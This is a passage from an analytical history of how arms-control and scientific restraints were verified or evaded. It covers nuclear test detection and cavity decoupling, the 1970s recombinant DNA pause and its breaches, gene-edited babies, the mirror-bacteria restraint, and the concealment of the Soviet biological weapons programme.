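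Small chemical explosions in 1959 and 1960 supported Latter, though they reduced the shaking by a factor of less than 300. In the decisive test, Sterling, the United States set off a nuclear device with a yield of about 380 tons in a Mississippi salt formation in December 1966. It shook the ground about as much as an ordinary buried explosion one-seventieth as large.

Sterling showed that a cavity can muffle a nuclear test, but conditions were favourable because a larger nuclear test two years earlier had already made the cavity. A government that wanted to hide its tests would have to dig its own and dispose of the rock without being seen. When American planners set out in 1962 to make a cavity for a 100-ton shot, they expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started on the cavity. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity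 recovery on June 22, 2020*, reports that chemical explosions in tunnel-shaped cavities reduced the seismic signal by only 5 to 10 times, and adds that vaporised material may seep through cracks to the surface. A test that no seismometer picks up may still release gases that other instruments can detect.

### What a 70-fold reduction does

For the hard rock at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, seismologists fitted this relation between magnitude m and yield Y in kilotons:

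m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

An ordinary five-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 0.70, or about 5.0. If a cavity muffles it 70-fold, it shakes the ground like an explosion of 5/70, or 0.071 kilotons. The logarithm of 0.071 is −1.15, so the magnitude falls to 4.45 − 0.75 × 1.15, or about 3.6.

*Identifying Seismic Events* gives a formula for N, the number of earthquakes of magnitude m or greater each year, based on a ten-year global count: log₁₀ N = 7.47 − 0.9m. It yields about 930 earthquakes at magnitude 5.0 and about 17,000 at 3.6. On Soviet land, where analysts could not use the sea to rule events out, lowering the magnitude from 5.0 to 3.6 would raise the number from about 23 a year to about 400.

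In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that stations outside the Soviet Union could identify 90% of seismic events there of magnitude 4.0 or more. That left about 18 earthquakes a year on Soviet land unidentified. The muffled five-kiloton shot falls below magnitude 4.0, and the office expected muffled shots of 1 to 10 kilotons to register lower still, at magnitudes of 2 to 3. Stations inside the country could have detected events down to magnitude 2.0 or 2.5, but specialists disagreed about how many of these events the stations could identify.

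Some seismic events cannot be clearly identified, but a secret test is still a risk because the cheater cannot know in advance whether analysts will identify it. Any given test above magnitude 4.0 had only a one-in-ten chance of escaping identification.

### Three inspections or seven

Since instruments would leave some events in doubt, the Western governments wanted inspectors to visit a sample of them. From 1960 they asked for about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government usually offered three. In late 1961 it withdrew that offer and insisted on remote monitoring, but a year later it again offered two or three, according to Burr and Montford.

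Better science led the United States to ask for fewer inspections. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes how American researchers cut their estimate of doubtful Soviet tremors above magnitude 4.75 from 60–100 a year to 10–15. The United States reduced its request to between eight and ten inspections, and then to seven in early 1963. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the visits would work, but Khrushchev would not go above three. Parallel talks on sealed automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil ended on 31 January with the Americans wanting seven stations and the Soviet side accepting three.

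In 1962 American officials expected 50 to 75 unidentified tremors of all sizes a year in the Soviet Union. If there were 60, ten of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose at random, seven inspections a year would have had a 74% chance of reaching at least one test site, and three would have had a 43% chance. Over three years the chances rise to 98% and 81%. Panofsky's panel had thought that a Soviet lead would take years of testing, so even three inspections a year would probably have exposed a programme large enough to matter. Neither number would have been much use against a single test, since seven inspections would have had a 12% chance of reaching it and three a 5% chance.

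These odds apply only if the inspectors find the right place. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device 350 metres under New Mexico, and seismologists calculated its depth as about 130 kilometres, where only an earthquake could occur. The explosion also lay outside the 200 square kilometres around its calculated position, so inspectors could not have gone to the site under the rules the Soviet Union had proposed. Kennedy had good reason to care about the inspection arrangements as much as the number of inspections. Muffled tests might not even have appeared on the list of suspicious events. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, told senators in 1962 that this muffling, called decoupling, could hide explosions of well over ten kilotons from the network the West was then proposing.

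Both governments were bargaining over more than seismology. Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the West wanted to bring in spies, and later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that "we were in a relatively weak position". Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which a total ban probably lacked. In March 1963 Romney testified that decoupling could reduce signals 200-fold, nearly three times the reduction later measured in the Sterling test.

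The two sides settled for the treaty of August 1963, which did not ban underground tests. It had no verification provisions, because each government trusted its own instruments to detect tests in the air, in space and under water. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers and India carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

Richards and Zavales conclude that American advisers had greatly underrated seismology. By the late 1960s it could do what the United States had demanded in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. Their case is persuasive for ordinary explosions but weaker for muffled ones. They thought muffled explosions were much harder to arrange than the advisers had feared, but they could not rule them out.

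### The test-ban network

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it is not yet in force because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it, including China and the United States, have not done so. A provisional organisation in Vienna already runs the treaty's monitoring network. Of 337 planned facilities, 307 have met its standards and are operating, according to CTBTO (2026), a statement by the organisation's head, Robert Floyd. The network detects waves in the ground, the sea and the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases.

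The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a tenth of the limit Penney hoped for in 1958. It detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, which ranged from about magnitude 4.1 in October 2006 to about 6.1 in September 2017. By the hard-rock formula, the first had a yield of roughly a third of a kiloton. But North Korea announced its tests and made no known effort to muffle them, so they are weak evidence of how well the network would detect tests that a government was trying to hide.

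Analysts can detect events below the network's routine detection limit by comparing new recordings with those of earlier events in the same place. Two events close together produce waves of similar shape, so a computer can search for the known shape even when noise nearly hides it. Kitov estimates the gain at about a factor of ten. The method works best where there are good recordings of earlier events.

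### The tremors of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of holding a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. NDTV's *How A 2020 Tremor Through Central Asia Unmasked China's Nuclear Secrets* reports that he said the Chinese military hid it by decoupling. On 17 February his colleague Christopher Yeaw put the event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and its magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. A station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles away had recorded it, and Yeaw traced it to Lop Nur, China's main test site. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reports.

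Floyd confirmed that the network had recorded something at 9:18, but he described two very small events, 12 seconds apart. If the positions he gave are right, the events were almost 60 kilometres apart and one explosion cannot have caused both, but positions calculated from such weak signals may be far off. He said the events were far below the 500-tonne limit and that nobody could establish their cause with confidence from these data alone.

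Under the hard-rock formula, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to an unmuffled explosion of about five tonnes. If a cavity muffled the signal 70-fold, the true yield would be about 380 tonnes. If a tunnel reduced it 5- to 10-fold, the yield would be 27 to 54 tonnes. These estimates are rough because the formula comes from much larger explosions. About 100,000 earthquakes a year reach that magnitude worldwide, and a few tonnes of conventional explosive could produce the same signal.

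Other evidence has not settled the matter. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that satellite images of the site neither supported nor disproved the charge, and that public earthquake databases showed no event there that day. A magnitude 4.1 earthquake occurred about 200 kilometres away, but more than an hour after the alleged test.

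Kitov reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June with the comparison method and found 30 small events in the wider region, 12 on the 22nd. Most fell in a nine-hour stretch of the day, which he takes as a hint of mining and other industry. He identified none as a nuclear test, and no analyst had yet checked the computer's list. The routine catalogue for the region is complete only down to about magnitude 4, so a test's absence from it is weak evidence that none took place.

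China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and an attempt "to fabricate excuses for resuming" American tests (Singh 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect*). China's last declared test was in 1996. On 11 February a Chinese government spokesman urged the United States to recommit itself to the nuclear powers' moratorium on testing. The suspicion about American motives has some basis, though a motive to resume testing does not make the accusation false. A 1992 law forbids American underground tests unless a foreign state conducts one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, so a finding against China could remove a legal barrier to American testing.

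An on-site inspection might resolve the dispute, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. Yeaw argued that a treaty whose monitors cannot detect small tests is "basically a fig leaf", Energy Daily reports. Floyd replies that the treaty does provide ways to examine small explosions and disputed claims, which governments could use if they brought it into force. Both men have a point, though inspectors arriving years after a five-tonne signal would find little evidence. Jacobson and Stein write that American officials feared the same situation in 1962, with the Soviet Union testing in secret and the West having only ambiguous evidence to show the other signatories.

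The United States has meanwhile tried to improve its instruments. On 30 September 2026 it set off a chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect decoupled tests. NNSA (2023), the agency that runs the American weapons programme, describes a similar experiment in the same tunnel in October 2023.

### What counts as zero

Governments also disagree about which of the smallest explosions the treaty bans. It forbids every nuclear explosion but does not define the term. The United States applies a "zero-yield" standard, which rules out any self-sustaining chain reaction. The standard permits subcritical experiments, in which ordinary explosives shock plutonium without starting such a reaction. The Los Alamos experiments of 1960–61 would violate this standard.

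American officials have accused Russia of breaking this standard. In May 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, said that Russia was probably not observing its moratorium in a way consistent with zero yield, and State Department reports later repeated the charge. The officials did not publish seismic evidence, and experiments this small might not produce any that distant stations could detect. In 2025, after President Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume testing, Russia said that it had kept to the global ban and would test if the Americans did, Fortune (2025) reported. Trump's energy secretary then said that the planned American tests were "noncritical explosions", according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

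A finding against Russia would therefore require proof that a chain reaction took place and agreement that the treaty forbids one so small. A government that reads the ban as allowing tiny releases of nuclear energy could carry them out and sincerely deny having tested. Seismographs cannot show whether a brief chain reaction occurred, because ordinary explosives produce most of the shaking in such experiments either way.

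Physicists have proposed a more direct check using neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. A fission explosion releases a burst of them, and chemical explosives release none. *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (2026) considers using neutrinos to show that blasts and subcritical experiments at old test sites are not nuclear explosions. The host country would have to allow the detector in, and the detector could rule out only yields large enough for it to register, so it could not settle a dispute about yields close to zero.

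## Moratoria that scientists imposed on themselves: recombinant DNA and after

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. A bacterium that takes in the joined DNA copies it each time it divides, so biologists can use bacteria to make many copies of, for example, a rat gene.

In 1974 the biologists who had developed recombinant DNA methods asked colleagues throughout the world to put off some of the experiments these methods made possible. They had no treaty or inspectors, and no one could detect the work from a distance, as seismologists detected nuclear tests, because it fitted on a laboratory bench.

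### The pause of 1974–75

The worry went back to the summer of 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a course that she planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Her instructor telephoned Berg to object, and Berg dropped the experiment. By early 1974 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had shown that genes from other species could be copied in bacteria. Other laboratories were asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry a foreign gene into a bacterium. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the requests came from scientists planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had dropped.

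In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, an open letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer, Cohen and seven others asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signers advised caution over joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA but did not ask anyone to stop. They admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the field, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

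That meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with about 150 people, 16 of them journalists. It ended the pause for most work. The organisers' report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), matched each kind of experiment to one of four levels of containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks. Scientists were to start with strict precautions and relax them as they learned more. The report deferred a few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

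David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by excluding discussion of the genetic engineering of people and military uses of gene splicing. The Soviet Union was secretly pursuing those military uses in the same years. The NIH committee met on the day the conference closed and adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules. The NIH issued full rules in the summer of 1976, and scientists who broke them risked losing federal money.

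### Why nobody is known to have broken the pause

Scientists gave up little by observing the pause. It lasted seven months, and everyone knew that a meeting would review it. It covered two types of experiment, and biologists could still do most of the work that excited them, including copying animal genes. A laboratory that waited lost no ground as long as its rivals waited too, and Cook-Deegan compares the scientists to racing drivers who hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag.

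Cheating would also have been awkward. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the years of controversy, describes molecular biologists in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) as a largely self-regulating network, with by far the largest number working in the United States. Only some of them had the new technique, and they depended on one another for plasmids, so a request for materials could reveal a plan. The two men whose method everyone was using had signed the letter. Above all, a cheater would have had to publish to get credit for the experiment.

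The pause did not stop people from preparing to profit from the technique. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method, shortly before the one-year deadline that US law set after publication. The application broke no rules, but the public knew little of it, and Berg worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that two co-authors of the original experiments refused to sign away their claims as inventors. Some Stanford biochemists feared that the university would seem to be urging others to go slowly while it filed for a patent.

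The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that scientists "universally observed" the pause, which is stronger than the evidence supports. No breach is known, but the signers had not asked laboratories to report anything, and nobody inspected them. Suppose a sceptic starts with a 10% suspicion that some laboratory broke the pause. If a breach had a 90% chance of coming to light by now, the lack of any known breach lowers that suspicion to about 1%. If the chance was only 30%, the suspicion falls only to about 7%.

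Later experience suggests that small breaches could escape notice. Cook-Deegan counted two breaches of the later NIH rules but missed at least one. AP's *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended* reported that Samuel Ian Kennedy, a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, acknowledged accidentally cloning a virus in violation of the rules. The case apparently dates from the summer of 1980, when Science News published *The Wrong Virus*. If a careful historian could overlook a breach that had been in the newspapers, an unreported experiment from 1974 could easily have gone unnoticed. But participants have since given long interviews and historians have gone through their letters, so a sustained secret project would probably have come to light by now, though a single discarded experiment might not have.

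### The insulin gene at San Francisco

Within a year of the NIH rules, a leading laboratory broke them. In early 1977 several groups were racing to clone the rat insulin gene, a step towards making human insulin in bacteria. They could use a cloning vector, the plasmid that carries the gene, only after the NIH committee had approved it and the NIH director had certified it. The UCSF group wanted to use pBR322, a new vector designed by colleagues in Boyer's laboratory. It was easier to work with than the older ones, and its designers expected it to be safer.

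The committee met from 15 to 17 January and approved pBR322 provisionally, pending more safety data. Boyer called a colleague from Miami with the news, and the colleague called Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months. Ullrich apparently did not know that approval and certification were separate steps. He told William Rutter, the head of the department, that he planned to go ahead, and Rutter agreed without checking.

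On 4 February Ullrich and others learned at a laboratory meeting that the NIH director had not certified the vector, pBR322. They made no more clones (bacteria carrying copies of the gene), but kept growing and examining the ones they had until at least 3 March. The university's biosafety committee later found "no satisfactory explanation" for this. On 1 March an NIH official told Howard Goodman, the laboratory's director, that nobody could use pBR322 yet. The next day Ullrich confirmed that he had the insulin gene, the first gene anyone had cloned from a mammal.

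In mid-March Rutter telephoned the NIH's deputy director, DeWitt Stetten. Rutter later testified that he framed the conversation to convey the fact "but not to create a need to disclose". The two men agreed that the laboratory should destroy the clones, and Ullrich said he did so on 19 March. Neither Rutter nor Goodman formally reported the breach to the NIH or the university's biosafety committee.

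The NIH certified another vector, pMB9, on 18 April. Three weeks later the group submitted a paper to *Science* that named pMB9 as the vector, and on 23 May Rutter and Goodman announced their success at a press conference without mentioning the breach. By then rumours were spreading. The chairman of the biosafety committee heard of the affair from a laboratory technician, but his committee received an incomplete account and did not realise that anyone had broken a rule. The NIH office in charge of the rules found out on 9 September, when the *Science* reporter Nicholas Wade telephoned to ask about it, although the agency's deputy director had known for six months. Wade's article appeared on 30 September, almost eight months after the laboratory meeting.

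The delay may have affected legislation. Congress was considering bills to regulate gene splicing in the spring of 1977, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach then could have led to a stricter, less flexible law. If UCSF had promptly reported an honest mistake, the news could instead have reassured legislators. By the time senators questioned Rutter in November, the pressure for a law was weakening.

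The 1977 inquiries accepted the researchers' account that the published work came from a second, legal experiment, and ended with "no further action". That October, the Harvard Crimson reported that some scientists in the field were questioning how the group had worked so quickly, when a Harvard team was taking considerably longer on similar experiments.

The laboratory's notebooks, which held evidence that could settle the matter, came out in court after the University of California sued the drug company Eli Lilly over its insulin patents. Walter Gilbert, who had led the rival Harvard team, testified as an expert. He compared the notebooks with the paper in *Science* and found that pieces of DNA in the paper started and stopped at the same points as pieces from the forbidden clones. He said a second experiment might have matched one of these pieces by chance, but not the others. An expert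 for the university conceded that another match was highly unlikely to be a coincidence.

The judge agreed with Gilbert in December 1995. The ruling also relied on identical registered letters that Rutter and Goodman had sent each other in March 1977, recording that they had kept the purified DNA and destroyed only the bacteria. Both men testified that they had later destroyed the DNA too, but the judge did not believe them. Rutter had told senators that the use of pBR322 had no commercial motive. But Goodman's notes showed that within two weeks of learning of the breach, he was negotiating with Lilly and with Genentech, a new company that Boyer had co-founded. He wrote "Lay low. Not approved." in a note of a call to Genentech.

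The judge ruled the patent unenforceable, and the university appealed. In *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, Lourie (1997) reversed that part of the decision because a patent examiner would not have cared which vector the group had used, but he accepted that pBR322 "appears to have been used". The ruling therefore cleared the researchers of cheating the patent office, but not of breaking the NIH rules or misreporting the experiment.

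Nobody was in danger. Tests in May 1977 showed pBR322 to be among the safest vectors available, and the NIH certified it on 7 July. The first breach was also an honest mistake. The concealment is more troubling for anyone who relies on publication to expose cheating, because the group published its result in a leading journal but, according to the trial judge, named a vector it had not used.

### A false alarm and a deliberate breach

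The false alarm at Harvard came soon after Wade's article, when the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, requested the NIH's files on Charles Thomas under the freedom-of-information law. Thomas had helped to write the rules. The missing agreement existed, but nobody had forwarded it to the NIH. Thomas had not behaved perfectly. To hurry his university's safety committee, he had told it that the NIH was holding up his grants until the committee approved his laboratory. Still, none of his researchers said that he had ever broken the rules.

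The NIH froze Thomas's money for recombinant DNA work for five months while it investigated. As a result, he suffered more than the UCSF group, even though he had complied and it had not. Searching the files could reveal a missing form, but it could not show that a laboratory had used one vector and recorded another.

Martin Cline, who headed a department at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), broke the rules on purpose. He wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by putting working genes into patients' cells, and in May 1979 he asked the university's ethics board for permission. The board consulted four outside experts, who all thought the experiment premature. In July 1980, before the board had decided, Cline treated a young woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. The board rejected his proposal the day after the last treatment.

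Cline had promised the hospital in Israel and both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he used it. American rules still applied to him abroad. The NIH rules covered DNA made with federal money wherever anyone used it, and UCLA's agreement with the government covered its researchers' work on human subjects in any country. The UCLA agreement mattered more, because Cline's worst offence was to deceive patients about an untested treatment. The treatment helped neither patient, though both lived for more than a decade with the help of a conventional therapy.

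Rumours of the experiment reached other blood researchers within weeks. An NIH ethicist telephoned Cline, who denied everything. In September the NIH wrote to UCLA, and in October the *Los Angeles Times* published the story after checking it with people in Italy and Israel. Cline had needed two hospitals, two patients and several collaborators, which helps to explain why his secret lasted only about three months. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to any application for NIH money. The punishment, which Cook-Deegan calls "swift and fair", damaged the reputation that Cline had probably hoped to enhance.

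### Who fell outside the rules

The NIH rules bound researchers who received government funding, which in the 1970s included nearly everyone in the field. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH committee, argues in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that researchers were likely to comply because they could lose their funding if they broke the rules.

Private companies had no such reason. Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976, before the NIH had published its rules. At a public hearing that year, critics objected that the rules would not cover privately funded work. Protesters at a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977 carried a sign demanding "public debate before private profit". Congress considered 16 bills over the next few years and passed none.

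Companies nevertheless mostly followed the rules, according to Cook-Deegan. Genentech and Lilly sent the NIH committee their plans for large-scale production, although nothing obliged them to. They had good reasons to cooperate, since a company that hoped to sell insulin made by bacteria needed doctors and regulators to trust it, and a scandal might have revived the bills in Congress. But the abstract of *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (*Science*, 1983) records that development of the first such medicine began before federal guidelines covered large-scale work or commercial products. Stanford claimed that its patent would help, because it could make following the NIH rules a condition of a licence. Yi finds little evidence that the patent controlled anyone in the cloning races that followed.

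The government's control over researchers through funding has since weakened. In 1986 the US government spent $6.8 billion on health research, slightly more than industry's $6.2 billion. By 1995 industry was spending $18.6 billion and the government $13.4 billion. A funding rule that covered almost every gene-splicing laboratory in 1976 would have left out much of the field twenty years later.

Refusing to fund a controversial technique can also push it out of sight. When the US government stopped paying for research on in vitro fertilisation, the work moved to private clinics, and in 1988 congressional analysts concluded that the government had lost its most direct way to influence it. In 1997 Cook-Deegan had heard of a pregnancy from combining a couple's genes with an egg from a second woman, but he did not know which country it was in. The technique, now known as three-person IVF, remains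 prohibited in the United States. In November 2026 Emma McDonald Kennedy, writing for the Center for Genetics and Society, described a STAT investigation that found clinics routinely offering it in countries without rules on it.

### The gene-edited babies of 2018

The question of restraint returned with gene editing, which changes DNA inside a living cell. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Like the signers of the Berg letter, they could not enforce this.

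He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, went ahead anyway. He edited embryos in the hope of making the children resistant to HIV, and twin girls were born in 2018. The public learned of the project on 25 November, when Antonio Regalado, a reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, described documents he had found in a Chinese registry of clinical trials. He Jiankui had registered the trial on 8 November, long after it had begun. The Associated Press, which had already interviewed him, reported the births within hours of Regalado's article.

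The trial registry exposed He Jiankui's work because he wanted recognition. Medical journals generally refuse to publish unregistered trials, so he could hardly claim the achievement while keeping the work secret. But Regalado's discovery of the registration brought the news forward only slightly. He Jiankui had already recorded videos announcing the births, and a summit on gene editing was due to open in Hong Kong two days later. The discovery was not timely detection, since the children had already been born.

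Other scientists could have raised the alarm much earlier. Several American researchers had known of his plans, and some learned by email in April 2018 that a woman was pregnant. At least one had tried to talk him out of it, but none went public. Some later said they had thought the information was confidential or had not known whom to tell. Gossip among colleagues had exposed Cline in three months, but here colleagues had better information and kept it to themselves, which weakens the idea that a close-knit field will police itself.

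A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 and fined him three million yuan. It found that he and two collaborators had forged ethics papers and confirmed that a third child had been born. Earlier that year, Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists had called in *Nature* for a new moratorium. For a fixed period, perhaps five years, no country would allow anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. After that, a country could go ahead only if it gave public notice and spent perhaps two years consulting others. Such a notice period constrains governments, but He Jiankui had not asked his government for permission.

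### Mirror bacteria

The most recent call for restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody had made at the time. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that it might spread without natural enemies. They argued that nobody should create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and they asked funders not to support such work. Some of them had previously hoped to build mirror cells themselves.

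As in 1974, the warning came from people who understood the technique, at a time when few laboratories could attempt it. No company had a product to protect. The proposed restraint does not cover work on mirror-image molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. But it has no end date, so it is closer to a ban than to the pause before Asilomar. Its limits are also harder to draw. A laboratory that makes ever larger mirror-image parts for medical reasons also brings a mirror cell closer, and scientists disagree about where to stop. One proposal is to stop short of a mirror ribosome, the machinery that makes a cell's proteins.

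Mirror-life restraint may be easier to monitor than the pause the Berg letter called for, because the work would take longer. The scientists who called for this restraint thought that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need large investments. At the illustrative 3% monthly chance of discovery used earlier, a secret ten-year project would have a 97% chance of being discovered, compared with 6% for a two-month experiment of the kind biologists could have done in 1974. If better tools cut the ten years to three, the chance would fall to 67%.

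## How the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons work

While American biologists were pausing a few gene-splicing experiments, the Soviet government was secretly paying its own biologists to apply the same methods to weapons banned by a treaty it had helped write. In 1961, the Soviet Union had hidden only its preparations for nuclear tests, but this time the secret work itself broke the agreement, and it continued for almost two decades.

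### What the Biological Weapons Convention forbids

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. Britain, which had already closed its own, proposed a treaty covering only biological weapons, which earlier negotiators had always treated together with chemical weapons. The Soviet Union resisted until 1971 and then settled the final text with the United States. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons.

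The British draft would also have banned research and set up on-site inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a statement to a US congressional committee (Leitenberg, 2014).

The ban therefore depends on purpose. Members may work with dangerous microbes for protective or other peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines, and the treaty sets no numerical limit on the quantities involved. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty gives inspectors no right to enter laboratories. To cheat, a government needed only a peaceful explanation for anything outsiders might see.

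### The expansion

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was stagnating. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak, because Stalin and Khrushchev had both supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports one scientist's claim that the military command considered closing the programme.

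Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist in his thirties, changed the prospects of the Soviet biological weapons work. He became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, and soon afterwards one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the party's Central Committee that the country needed the new biology for its weapons. He is said to have modelled the memorandum on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. The account of the memorandum comes from a defector who heard about it from friends but never read it.

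Several weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg, who co-wrote a history of the programme, that Ovchinnikov cared little about weapons and wanted money and influence for his field. In a possibly apocryphal story, he said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". His chief military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, a physician who had directed the army's biological work since the 1950s.

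Because the archives are closed, historians disagree about when the government decided to expand the programme. Leitenberg writes that the Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, little more than three months before the Soviet Union signed the Convention. Zilinskas places the decision only between 1969 and 1971. In *Biohazard*, Alibek and Handelman (1999) describe a secret decree of 1973. Ken Alibek was a military doctor who became second in command of the programme's civilian arm before he left for the United States in 1992. These accounts may refer to different decrees in one series. If Leitenberg's date is right, the government never meant to comply, and it approved the expansion before anyone had copied a foreign gene in a bacterium.

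The military ran the new programme through the 15th Directorate of the Ministry of Defence, which Smirnov headed until 1985. Much of the research went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that the government founded in 1973 or 1974. The 15th Directorate funded Biopreparat, supervised its work and supplied most of its staff. The Academy of Sciences provided institutes and expert advice. In 1975, the year of the Asilomar meeting, a secret council attached to the Academy approved a plan to use genetic engineering on disease agents.

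### Sites and staff

Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, estimates that the programme had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff, and she divides it among five bodies. She visited 16 of the sites and interviewed more than 100 of the scientists.

| Body | Sites | Staff in the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | just under 40 | about 30,000 |
| Ministry of Defence | about a dozen | about 15,000 |
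| Ministry of Agriculture | 6 | about 10,000 |
| Ministry of Health | about a dozen | no figure |
| Academy of Sciences | 5 | no figure |

The sites in the table add up to about 75, far more than her total, probably because some institutes did only occasional weapons work. Other counts vary for similar reasons. Leitenberg also gives 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology) counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) lists only nine major facilities for the 1980s, four of them military.

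The staff figures agree more closely, but they are not independent. Alibek and Handelman put the workforce at more than 60,000 in the late 1980s, including some 30,000 at Biopreparat, and Smithson relies on their book for much of her breakdown. Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, told Congress that Biopreparat had over half of the staff, slightly more than the figures in his book imply. Far fewer people were experts on deadly pathogens. A Federation of American Scientists profile of Biopreparat estimates that it had 1,000 to 2,000 of them.

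Alibek's claims about the weapons themselves need more caution. He describes a decision in 1988 to arm long-range missiles with disease agents, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had such a warhead. American intelligence officials thought Alibek exaggerated how much the factories produced, though later visits to the plants revealed enormous capacity.

### Cover with real output

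Biopreparat passed for a pharmaceutical organisation because many of its plants made medicines and veterinary products for sale at home and abroad. A customer or visiting official would have found a genuine business. Biopreparat's headquarters were in a quiet Moscow side street, in the former mansion of the vodka merchant Pyotr Smirnoff. Alibek recalled that a car with American diplomatic plates once stopped outside. Several people got out, looked at the fence and drove away, and the staff talked about it for days.

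Soviet officials called a cover story a "legend", and they prepared one for every secret activity. The best legend for weapons research was defence against disease. The Ministry of Health ran a network of anti-plague institutes, which protected the country from dangerous infections and, in a programme called Problem 5, from biological attack. Problem 5 was real, and the Convention allowed it. If a local official asked what a Biopreparat institute was doing, the staff could say the work was defensive and therefore secret.

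The anti-plague institutes also had to report findings of military interest, which saved the weapons laboratories from repeating the research. Most of the institutes' scientists knew nothing about the offensive programme, so they could sincerely describe their work as defensive.

### What the staff knew

The government also told cover stories to its own employees. Smithson describes four levels of access. Most scientists began in research posts that seemed ordinary, except that their managers told them not to talk to colleagues in neighbouring laboratories. At the second level, they learned that the work was part of a secret programme but were told it was meant to defend against American weapons. At the third, managers admitted that it was offensive. Those at the fourth level learned about particular weapons and some of the links between projects. The scientists signed a secrecy pledge at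 each step.

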